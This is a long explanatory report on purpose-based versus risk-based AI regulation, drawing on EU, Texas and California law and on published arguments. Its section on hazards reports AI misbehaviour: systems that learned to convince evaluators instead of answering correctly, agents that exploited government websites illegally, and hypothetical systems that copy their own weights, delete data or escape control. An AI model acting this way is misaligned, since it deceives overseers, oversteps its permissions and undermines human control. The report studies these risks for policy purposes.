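# Purpose-based and risk-based regulation of AI: whether to target malicious actors or hazards in the systems themselves

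## What each approach regulates

Purpose-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) punishes people who use AI to do specific kinds of harm. Its supporters argue that this is the right target because AI companies have no wish to build destructive systems. Risk-based regulation applies to the systems themselves and the companies that build them. Those who favour it reply that a system able to do many things can cause serious harm that nobody intended.

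U.S. states have enacted both kinds of rule. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. A purpose-based Texas statute, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. California's SB 53 takes a risk-based approach, requiring large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, regardless of what their customers do with the models.

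### Rules, models and the people in the chain

A purpose-based rule applies because of what someone uses an AI system for, or intends to use it for. The purpose may be criminal or legitimate. For example, a rule could require every tool for screening job applicants to pass a bias test, even if nobody involved intends harm. A risk-based rule applies because of the harm a system could cause, regardless of who uses it or what they intend. Such a rule could require a security test for every model that can find and exploit flaws in network software.

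Rules also differ in whether they impose duties before any harm occurs (ex ante) or punish or compensate for it afterwards (ex post). The Institute for Law & AI classes licences and pre-release tests as preventive measures, and orders to take down harmful content as responsive ones. Tort liability, the civil law under which an injured person sues for damages, compensates victims after the harm and also makes companies more careful beforehand, because they may have to pay.

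The choice between regulating uses and regulating systems mattered less with older AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a task-specific system by picking a task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, and training the system on examples of it. A rule about lending decisions is then, in practice, a rule about the system. A general-purpose model is trained more broadly, for example by filling in missing words across huge quantities of text, and can do many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. Other people can then adapt it, through instructions or a little further training, without knowing how its developer built it. A rule about lending would then apply to the lender but might not apply to the company that made the model.

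The Institute for Law & AI counts seven groups involved in producing and using AI: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, deployers of applications, platforms such as online marketplaces, and end users. The dispute mostly concerns three of them. The developer builds a model, the deployer puts it to use in a product, service or organisation, and the user operates the resulting system. One company can fill more than one role. OpenAI, for example, builds its GPT models and offers them to the public in ChatGPT.

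These roles overlap in practice. Wang and colleagues point to firms that retrain a model for a particular field and others that build it into a larger application. Afterward, nobody can cleanly separate the contributions to see whose caused a harm. The developer of a hiring tool knows that people will use it for hiring, but the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot foresee its final use. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a defendant could foresee.

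Under European law, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is therefore the tool's provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

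### Two meanings of "risk-based"

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law labelled "risk-based", sorts most systems by purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe an approach that classes systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, with stricter rules for riskier classes. For stand-alone systems, though, the high-risk classification depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for the product. The Commission calls this "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because the system's purpose stays the same. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory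 tasks, which also depends on what the system is for.

The Act also has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. European policymakers added them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 caught them off guard during negotiations, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). These rules include a category that covers a model on its own, before anyone has built it into a product. A model can qualify if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

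The duties that follow, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, do not refer to any particular use. The provider must evaluate the model, attack it to find its weaknesses, and reduce large-scale risks that may come from its development, marketing or use.

The label "risk-based" therefore covers both stricter rules for riskier uses and rules for systems that are dangerous however they are used. From here on, this report uses the term only in the second sense. Under that definition, the Act's high-risk list is purpose-based, while its duties for the most capable models are risk-based.

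The risk-based part has also come into effect first. The duties for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Article 55* in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. The duties for high-risk uses were due to follow a year later, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new date for the listed uses, which include hiring, is 2 December 2027.

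### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model. A student uses it to correct the grammar in an essay. A software company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. A criminal uses it to break into a company's network. The table shows who would have which obligations under two hypothetical laws, one purely purpose-based and the other purely risk-based.

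| Use | Pure purpose-based law | Pure risk-based law |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Nobody owes a duty. | Before release, the developer must test the model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. |
| Ranking job applicants | Before sale, the software company must test the tool for bias. During use, the employer must keep a person in charge of decisions. | The developer owes the same duty as for grammar. The software company and the employer owe nothing. |
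| Attacking a network | The criminal faces prosecution after the attack. The developer owes nothing unless it built the model for such attacks. | The developer owes the same duty as for grammar, whether or not an attack ever happens. |

A purpose-based law can treat similar tools differently depending on their use. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores candidates and gives recruiters a "top 5" is high-risk, even though the recruiters may overrule it. Tools that help a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy or only schedule interviews are not high-risk, though all three could run on the same model. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 53*, a passage of the Act's preamble, similarly assigns a lower risk to a system meant to improve the language of a finished document, even in a sensitive field, because the system only adds to work that a person has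 already done.

A risk-based law cannot distinguish between users by their purposes, since its duties apply before anyone knows who the users will be. A student who uses a model to check grammar therefore helps pay for tests of its hacking ability. A developer that skips those tests breaks the law even if no criminal ever uses the model, while one that tests properly may have complied even if an attack later succeeds. The law does not cover models too weak to count as dangerous, although an employer could still use one to rank job applicants and treat some of them unfairly.

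In a variant of the third case, nobody means any harm, but the model breaks into the network while carrying out an ordinary task. A law that punishes only malicious purposes has no offender to charge. The risk-based law still applies, because the developer's duty does not depend on a criminal being involved.

Actual laws are less tidy, as the job-ranking case shows. Suppose the employer pastes the applications into an ordinary chatbot instead of using a specialist tool. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. The European Commission's draft guidelines place more responsibility on providers. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the intended purpose,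 particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service will not help a provider whose marketing promotes it. But an employer who uses a system for hiring when that was not part of its intended purpose may take on a provider's duties.

The Commission's reading is closer to the Act's definition, which refers to the use the provider intends. The reading is still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If the reading stands, a purpose-based rule will bind the makers of general-purpose tools because of what people could foreseeably do with them, which makes it close to a risk-based rule.

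### Intention, responsibility and timing

People debating these approaches tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether harm requires bad intent, who should bear the duty, and whether that duty applies before or after the harm occurs.

The Texas law shows how narrow an intention test can be. As Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out, the constitutional clause does not cover a company that intends to impair someone's rights but also has another reason for the system. Another clause covers systems developed or deployed in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, which leaves out a chatbot that does so by accident. The European hiring rules are also purpose-based but require no bad intention, so targeting uses is a different policy from targeting malice.

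An intention test also doesn't settle who should bear the duty. The Texas prohibitions cover people who develop AI systems as well as those who deploy them, so they can apply to a malicious developer. The Institute for Law & AI borrows a principle from tort law to choose among the parties, placing the burden on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. This suggests placing it on developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, such as a chatbot inventing facts, and perhaps on the user for deliberate misuse. The principle doesn't clearly single out one party when a chatbot offers false medical advice and someone follows it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

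Whether a law acts before or after harm occurs is a separate choice. An earlier version of the Texas bill contained comprehensive design requirements for high-risk systems in the private sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*, the version that replaced it dropped them and concentrated on prohibiting specific harmful uses. Under SB 53, California can sue a developer for up to $1 million for failing to report a safety incident or to follow its own safety framework, whether or not anyone meant harm. A legislature could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any damage afterwards, even if they did not intend it.

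People who want the law to target malicious actors usually also want it to apply to users and to act after the harm. Those who want it to target hazards in the systems usually want duties on developers before release. But the choice of target does not logically determine whom the law should regulate or when. Someone who believes that criminals cause nearly all serious harm can still want developers to test their models before release, because a handful of large companies are easier to find than thousands of anonymous attackers. Someone who worries mainly about accidents can still prefer liability afterwards, because legislators writing rules in advance have to guess which accidents will happen.

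## The case for targeting harmful uses and malicious actors

Supporters of purpose-based rules want the law to target people who do harm with AI models rather than regulate the models themselves. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) argues from the precedent of computers, where no single law governs how engineers build them but anyone who uses one to commit a crime is liable. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups and stands to gain if lawmakers don't regulate model developers.

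Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who favours open-source software, had made much of the same case 18 months earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a group that included many people connected to OpenAI or Google. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps a licence to build them.

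Supporters' main arguments concern how much a developer can control, what the law already forbids, what new rules would cost small firms, whether anyone could enforce them, and who would end up with the power. Supporters often add that developers have no reason to build destructive systems, but the main arguments don't depend on that claim.

### What the maker of a general tool can control

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a computer that can't be used to email a blackmail threat, and he thinks the same is true of a model that can attempt almost any task. He describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns other numbers. It has no effect on the world until someone connects it to a system that acts on the results. He concludes that training a model cannot in itself be harmful, and that the law should begin to apply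 when someone puts the model to use.

A spammer and a satisfied customer, for example, can both ask a chatbot for help writing a glowing product review. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a model is unlikely to be able to tell them apart. A developer that blocked such requests would turn away the customer too. The article supports the approach of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which banned fake reviews without regulating the models' developers.

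Tests before release face a similar difficulty. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), regulators who relied on them would have to anticipate every harmful task a model might receive, every setting it might work in and every tool it might use, including some that will not exist until after the test.

The argument for targeting harmful uses doesn't depend on a malicious actor being behind every harm. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, the New York University academics Dhar and Sedoc (2026) accept that nobody can currently ensure that AI systems act as people intend. They cite Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had acted illegally by exploiting flaws in government websites. They consider a technical guarantee against such behaviour practically impossible, so they want guardrails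 on how people use AI and on the consequences of that use.

These arguments are persuasive against a law that would make developers guarantee safety, but much less so against one that requires precautions. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for illicit requests and make the model harder to trick. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) lists both among the jobs for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, even though he opposes a central government regulator for AI.

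### Harms that are already illegal

Fraud is a crime whether the swindler writes the emails or has a chatbot write them. Perault says that in most cases existing law prohibits the harmful conduct whether or not someone uses AI, and he points to statutes on deceptive trade practices, antitrust, fraud and civil rights. A rule about how engineers train models would not change whether a court can convict the swindler, so he sees such rules as a burden on innovation that does not directly help victims.

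Laws about outcomes can also remain useful as technology changes. HIPAA, the US health privacy statute, predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine, yet it governs how AI tools handle patients' data, as Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues from the same idea that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. John Chisholm made the same case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (October 2026), noting that the EU was delaying parts of its AI Act while American legislators hurried to write new laws.

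In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already oversees software that controls reactors, the Federal Aviation Administration software that controls aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration software in medical devices. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Konstantine Arkoudas uses these agencies to argue that regulation should address specific problems, industry by industry. Nobody regulates software in general, because a high school student's tic-tac-toe program has nothing in common with a reactor controller. He thinks a general law on AI would make as little sense as a general law on software.

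The comparison suits task-specific AI better than general-purpose models, which don't belong to any one industry. But civil rights law still applies to an employer who uses a model to discriminate, even if the model is too weak for a risk-based rule to cover.

Existing laws still have to be enforced, and Perault concedes that governments may have to spend resources to do so. Many criminal laws also require intent or at least recklessness, so they may not cover accidents.

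### The cost to small developers

Perault worries mainly about startups, which he calls "Little Tech". A startup that wants to build a model already needs expensive computing power, scarce engineers and infrastructure. Unlike a large company, it can't put dozens of lawyers and engineers on a complicated set of rules. If the rules drive startups out, customers will have fewer models to choose from.

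He contrasts this with the early internet. Lawmakers placed no duties on the developers of TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers exchange data, or of the protocols behind websites and email. Anyone could build with these protocols, and people who used them to break the law were liable.

Liability, like paperwork, could favor large companies. Howard warned that if the law made the creators of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools (quoted in Willison, 2024).

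The strength of the argument about costs to startups depends on which companies a law covers. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, and a company that can spend that much on one model can also pay for safety tests. California's SB 53 places its duties on large developers. Perault gives no figure for what any rule on models would cost a startup.

A fixed technical threshold meant to spare startups would eventually cover them if the legislature never updated it. Ball points out that the frontier moves quickly, and that many more firms will later be able to build models as powerful as those only the largest companies can build today. He estimated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year, with computing costs falling as well.

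### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has a file of them can run the model. The file is cheap to copy, so once a developer has published it, no regulator can get every copy back, and anyone with a copy can alter the model as they please. Howard notes that an open-weight model could therefore never offer the safety guarantees of a closed one, even if both were trained the same way.

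To control models, a state would have to stop the first copy from leaking, and Howard doubts that it could. Thieves can bribe or blackmail employees. Any large company, and most governments, could find $100 million to train its own model. Volunteers could pool their home computers over the internet. By Howard's count, gaming machines had more computing power than AI did in 2023, though companies have since built AI data centres quickly. He argues that governments would have to monitor every computer in the world to close all these routes.

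The same problem exists between countries. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin accepts that states can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he separates this from regulating the development of more capable systems. Dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are pursuing that development with published knowledge and commercially available computing power, so no government can decide alone which capabilities will exist. Koonin complains that people who talk of "regulating AI" as a single project make controls on development seem credible by relying on the fact that rules on use are clearly feasible.

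Supporters of open models want the law to distinguish between releasing weights and deploying a system. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) blames the drafters' failure to define "release" or "deploy" for the faults of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. A law that regulates deployment would cover a hospital that connects a model to its patient records, but need not cover a researcher who posts the weights.

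However, the fact that nobody can recall published weights is also a reason to check them before publication, when a check can still prevent harm. Howard argues that the check would fail anyway, because someone else would soon train or steal an equivalent model. That may be true over several years, but even a one-year delay could give hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare. Ball finds no clear solution. He judged in 2025 that the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but said that this could change with later models.

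### Who would hold the power

Howard argues that if nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, a safety rule can only work by keeping people away from the model itself. The public would get a narrow interface such as ChatGPT, while employees of a few companies would have the full version. Those insiders could study the weights, retrain the model and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow. A licensing board would decide who could join them, making it potentially the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for lobbying.

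He would rather give everyone access. Most people are not criminals, and he expects that security researchers and biologists with full use of the best models would find and counter threats faster than a handful of companies could.

Howard considers two futures for AI. If it turns out to be significant but not overwhelming, he says, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and give established firms some undue influence, which would be "a shame". His warning about the destruction of society applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. But in that future a criminal with an unrestricted model would also be far more dangerous, and the good intentions of most people may not help if one attacker can do damage that thousands of defenders can't undo.

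The forces he describes concentrate power even without licensing. He names Google's data, its own chips and the feedback it collects from users. A rule on models could strengthen these advantages, but they would remain if lawmakers did nothing.

Howard also believed that legislators had time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. This part of his essay is much less convincing now. By October 2026 Dhar and Sedoc, who also prefer rules on use, were describing the pace of new uses as "blistering" and calling legislation urgent.

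Governments can abuse control over models too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that in 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a public explanation. Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users. The administration did not need a licensing law to impose the controls. People who fear licensing see the episode as evidence that only a few people have to agree for a widely used model to become unavailable.

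### The free-speech objection to licensing

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish a model may also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get the government's permission before they speak. A licence requirement would be a prior restraint if publishing a model counts as speech.

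Courts have faced a similar question about encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that the government's export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. A year later another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that source code is protected speech, but said judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

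The Cato Institute goes further and holds that AI tools themselves are speech, because they reflect their developers' views and choices and help users express their own. A more cautious analysis in Lawfare divides an AI system into the user's inputs, the outputs, the algorithms that produce the outputs, and the model's weights. It argues that lawmakers can regulate AI systems but need to specify which part they are regulating, or the law may fail on free-speech grounds.

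The objection is strongest for algorithms that programmers write for other people to read, and for text that people produce with a model's help. It is weaker for model weights, because no human can read billions of numbers for their meaning, and people share them mainly so that a computer can run them. Weights may still count as scientific communication, since researchers study them, and it is uncertain how far courts would extend the encryption cases.

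Few American laws have tested the free-speech objection, because states have chosen milder tools than licensing. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even the Cato Institute finds no major new threat to speech in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that would require regular independent audits of large frontier developers. But Cato fears that audits, disclosures and nominally voluntary standards could together push developers to narrow what their models will say. The free-speech objection is therefore a serious obstacle to licensing but a much smaller one to the rules on models that states have adopted so far.

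### What supporters ask for

Perault asks for better enforcement. Prosecutors may need technical training to build cases against people who commit crimes with AI, and state and federal agencies may need to share what they learn. He proposes no budget, but if prosecution is to be the main protection, police and prosecutors will need enough funding for staff to keep up with the crimes AI makes easier to commit.

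He would accept new laws as long as they address a risk for which there is evidence and do more good than harm. Examples include the FTC's ban on fake reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a federal measure against sexually explicit deepfakes (fabricated images of real people). Both target a particular abuse and the people who commit it.

In addition to prosecution, Howard supported the EU's plan to regulate high-risk applications. He would require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and in some cases to undergo safety checks and audits first. He would also protect the places where an attacker could do damage, for instance by securing laboratory DNA printers that criminals could use to make a pathogen. He admits this would be a big job but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

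These proposals place duties on people before any harm occurs, and so do many of the agencies on Arkoudas's list. Makers of some medical devices, for example, need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling them. Supporters of use-based rules therefore disagree about when to intervene. Perault relies mostly on punishment after harm occurs, while Howard and Arkoudas would keep or add preventive checks in particular fields.

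They also disagree about whether rules on use are enough. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), Bronwyn Howell, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, says that managing risk in every industry that applies AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. Howell says that frontier developers can't and shouldn't manage risk alone, which still leaves them responsible for part of it. This is a weaker and more defensible claim than Perault's.

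### Ball's two objections

Ball accepts much of this. He thinks prosecution after the fact should remain the main way to deal with crimes people commit with AI. But he argues that use-based regulation easily becomes onerous, and that even a well-designed version is insufficient.

Ball's first complaint is that many use-based laws are preventive paperwork. He cites a 2024 Colorado statute on AI and consumer protection, and the AI Act's requirement that some deployers assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Such laws require an ordinary company that adopts an AI tool to document its risks, on top of its existing duties. The documents do not establish what responsible use of AI in that field would look like. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an earlier piece from Ball's newsletter, had highlighted another writer's warning that rules based on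 "use" or "risk" sound market-friendly but often apply much more broadly than expected.

Perault can reply that he never asked for such laws. Punishing fraud and discrimination after they happen adds no paperwork for honest companies. Supporters who want some prevention can adopt Ball's own suggestion that regulators write measurable standards for the industries they oversee. A health regulator might set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and let the hospital decide how to meet it. This approach addresses the complaint about paperwork, but it weakens the argument about small firms. Far more companies use AI than build frontier models, so a preventive rule on uses can burden many more small businesses than a rule on a few developers would.

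The other objection concerns scale. Ball imagines an AI agent that commits 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based regime, the police would have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer might owe nothing and would have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. Taxpayers would pay for the police, an arrangement Ball calls "fundamentally unjust".

Part of the reply is that 10,000 frauds need not require 10,000 investigations. If one gang runs the agent, the police have one gang to find, and each payment is evidence. This argument is weaker if the gang is abroad, or if hundreds of gangs run similar agents. Ball expects the second problem, since he estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given AI capability would fall about tenfold in a year.

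Howard's essay offers a better reply, which is that toolmakers are generally not held responsible when someone misuses their product, unless they were negligent or otherwise clearly and directly contributed to the harm. On that view, a developer that knew its agent was defrauding people and did nothing could owe the victims damages, even if the law had no special rules for models. The threat of damages would give the developer a reason to act earlier.

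This concession is in tension with Howard's later warning that liability would leave only big businesses able to make general-purpose tools. He could reconcile the two by limiting liability to developers that ignored clear signs of abuse. The publisher of an open-weight model would then rarely be liable, because it usually can't see what people do with their copies. Even a successful lawsuit would come after 10,000 people had lost their money. Like Howard, Ball doesn't want lawsuits to be the main pressure on developers, but he insists that any sound system must make them bear some of the cost of the harm their products enable.

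## The case for targeting hazards in general-purpose systems

Supporters of risk-based rules worry less about deliberate harm, like the frauds in Ball's example, than about harm that has no wrongdoer, such as a market crash that many trading programs cause together, because a law against malicious actors does nothing to prevent it. Purpose-based rules on legitimate uses can prevent some unintended harm, but only in the uses that legislators thought to list. Supporters therefore want developers of general-purpose models to look for hazards and reduce them before anyone gets hurt.

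### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 most people working on AI policy divided the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system failing. Policymakers who look only at that step tend to punish culprits and fix faulty machines, and may overlook the conditions that made the harm likely.

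The main example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. Nobody intended any harm, but the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

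Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a third category, structure, for harm that comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their test is whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, they compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

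Dafoe also co-wrote a more recent classification from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. It divides accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want, for instance by giving a convincing answer that it has the information to recognise as false. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its actions will lead to harm. The paper uses "know" loosely, counting a bias the model picked up in training as knowledge.

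The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories of risk. More than 100 experts helped to produce it after governments asked for a shared scientific assessment, and it takes no position on what the law should be. Its third category, "systemic risks", covers harm from the widespread use of AI across society. The EU's AI Act uses that phrase for something else, so "structural risk" is clearer.

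| Kind of harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately uses AI to do harm | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A system behaves in a way that neither its developer nor its user wanted | Accidents | Misalignment and mistakes | Malfunctions |
| Many people, firms or systems interact, with no single one at fault | Structure | Structural risks | Systemic risks |

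Real cases can fall into more than one row. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its weights off the developer's servers. The table can't show how common each kind of harm is, but it does show that a law aimed only at malicious actors would address the harms in the first row and leave those in the other two unregulated unless other laws covered them.

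### How a system learns the wrong goal

Developers train a general-purpose model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than by writing goals into its code. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more of what earned a reward. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

The reward used to train an AI system only approximates what the developer wants. In one experiment, researchers trained AI systems with feedback from human evaluators, who wanted correct answers but could only reward answers that looked correct to them. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

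The other is that the model learns the wrong thing from an accurate reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than the coin, and nobody could have told this from its score while the coin stayed there.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the danger from a misaligned system depends heavily on the importance of the systems it works with, what it can reach (such as the internet or cloud servers) and what it has permission to do. An agent that misses a coin in a video game does no damage. But an agent with a similar flaw that manages a company's cloud servers could delete data or copy itself, even though the company didn't ask for this and the developer didn't intend it.

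It is uncertain how far this problem will grow. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way. They also reported early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive, and that models had become better at telling a test from real use. Anthropic later disclosed that its agents had acted illegally. Those agents did not permanently escape human control, but no criminal was directing them.

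Supporters of risk-based rules argue that a duty to look for misalignment has to include the developer to achieve much. The developer chose the rewards, can inspect the model's internal workings and can retrain it, while a company that rents access to the model sees only its answers.

### Errors in a complex setting

A system can have the right goal and still cause damage because it lacks a fact. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent runs a power grid and tries to keep the power on, as its operator wants. The agent has no record that one transmission line needs maintenance, so it sends the line its usual load. The line burns out and people lose power.

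Bengio and colleagues list more familiar errors, such as invented facts, faulty computer code and misleading advice. A person can notice an error in a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but people have less time to step in when an agent acts on its own. Current techniques make these failures rarer, but not rare enough for many high-stakes settings.

Mistakes by AI systems are the hazard that least requires special rules for models. Shah and colleagues think that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when no adversary is trying to defeat it. They suggest making the system more capable, keeping it out of extremely high-stakes settings, checking its actions before they take effect and introducing it in stages. A grid operator could do most of this, and an energy regulator could require it.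 Even Howard and Arkoudas favour checks of this kind.

### Damage from many reasonable choices

In 2010, automated trading programs belonging to many different companies reacted to one another and erased more than $1 trillion of US stock market value within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses this "flash crash" to illustrate harm for which nobody in particular is responsible.

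They sort large-scale harm from AI into six types, according to whose actions led to it and whether those people acted deliberately:

- No single group is mainly accountable for the technology, as in the flash crash.
- A system has a much bigger effect than its creators expected, for instance because a research prototype leaks from a laboratory.
- Creators expect a large effect but not a harmful one, and turn out to be wrong.
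- Creators foresee the harm and accept it as a side effect of making money or gaining influence.
- Criminals build AI in order to do harm.
- States use AI as a weapon.

In this scheme, harm is intended in only two of the six types, those involving criminals and states. The other four don't necessarily account for two-thirds of all harm, since some types are more common than others. But they do show a gap in laws that depend on intention. A company that sells a product it knows will damage people's mental health belongs to the fourth type. Its purpose is profit, so a "sole intent" test like the one in Texas would not cover it.

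Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story about how diffuse responsibility could become dangerous on a much larger scale. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that automate can produce goods more cheaply and negotiate faster, so firms that keep human staff fall behind. The automated firms prefer to trade with one another, because humans are slow. Eventually mining, construction, power, transport and manufacturing companies supply each other in a closed loop with no people involved, which Critch and Russell call a "production web". Products are cheap and most people are better off for a while. But auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time people realize the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, everyone depends on them for basic needs.

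Each company that bought the software made a sensible decision, so a prosecutor who examined them one by one might never find a crime. Critch and Russell compare the problem to small amounts of lead in food, which no one can notice in a single meal but which slowly damage the health of a population. Governments dealt with such hazards by testing food, without having to show that anyone intended harm.

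The "gradual disempowerment" argument, published in 2025, extends this reasoning to society. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles better, institutions have less reason to care what people want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the argument as a sequence in which people first lose jobs and a say in economic decisions. AI-generated content then comes to shape culture, while AI systems run a state that works efficiently but gives citizens little part in governing. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any step looking alarming at the time.

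Jedlička's main objection is that the argument leaves out resistance. It includes feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken workers' political influence, but not feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs can strike, vote, organise boycotts or demand new laws. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict, and thinks the future could unfold in many more ways than such accounts allow.

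This objection weakens the argument as a forecast, but it is a much weaker reason for governments to leave the problem alone, because new laws are one of the main forms of resistance. Jedlička also warns that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

Another common objection is that if every AI system faithfully served its user, people could ask their systems what was likely to happen and what to do about it. Defenders answer that companies and governments will control most powerful systems, and that a system can serve a company faithfully while the company neglects everyone else. Even so, the company's shareholders would presumably keep their wealth, so this seems more likely to leave a few people in power than to leave nobody in power. The economic evidence is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of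 AI on overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

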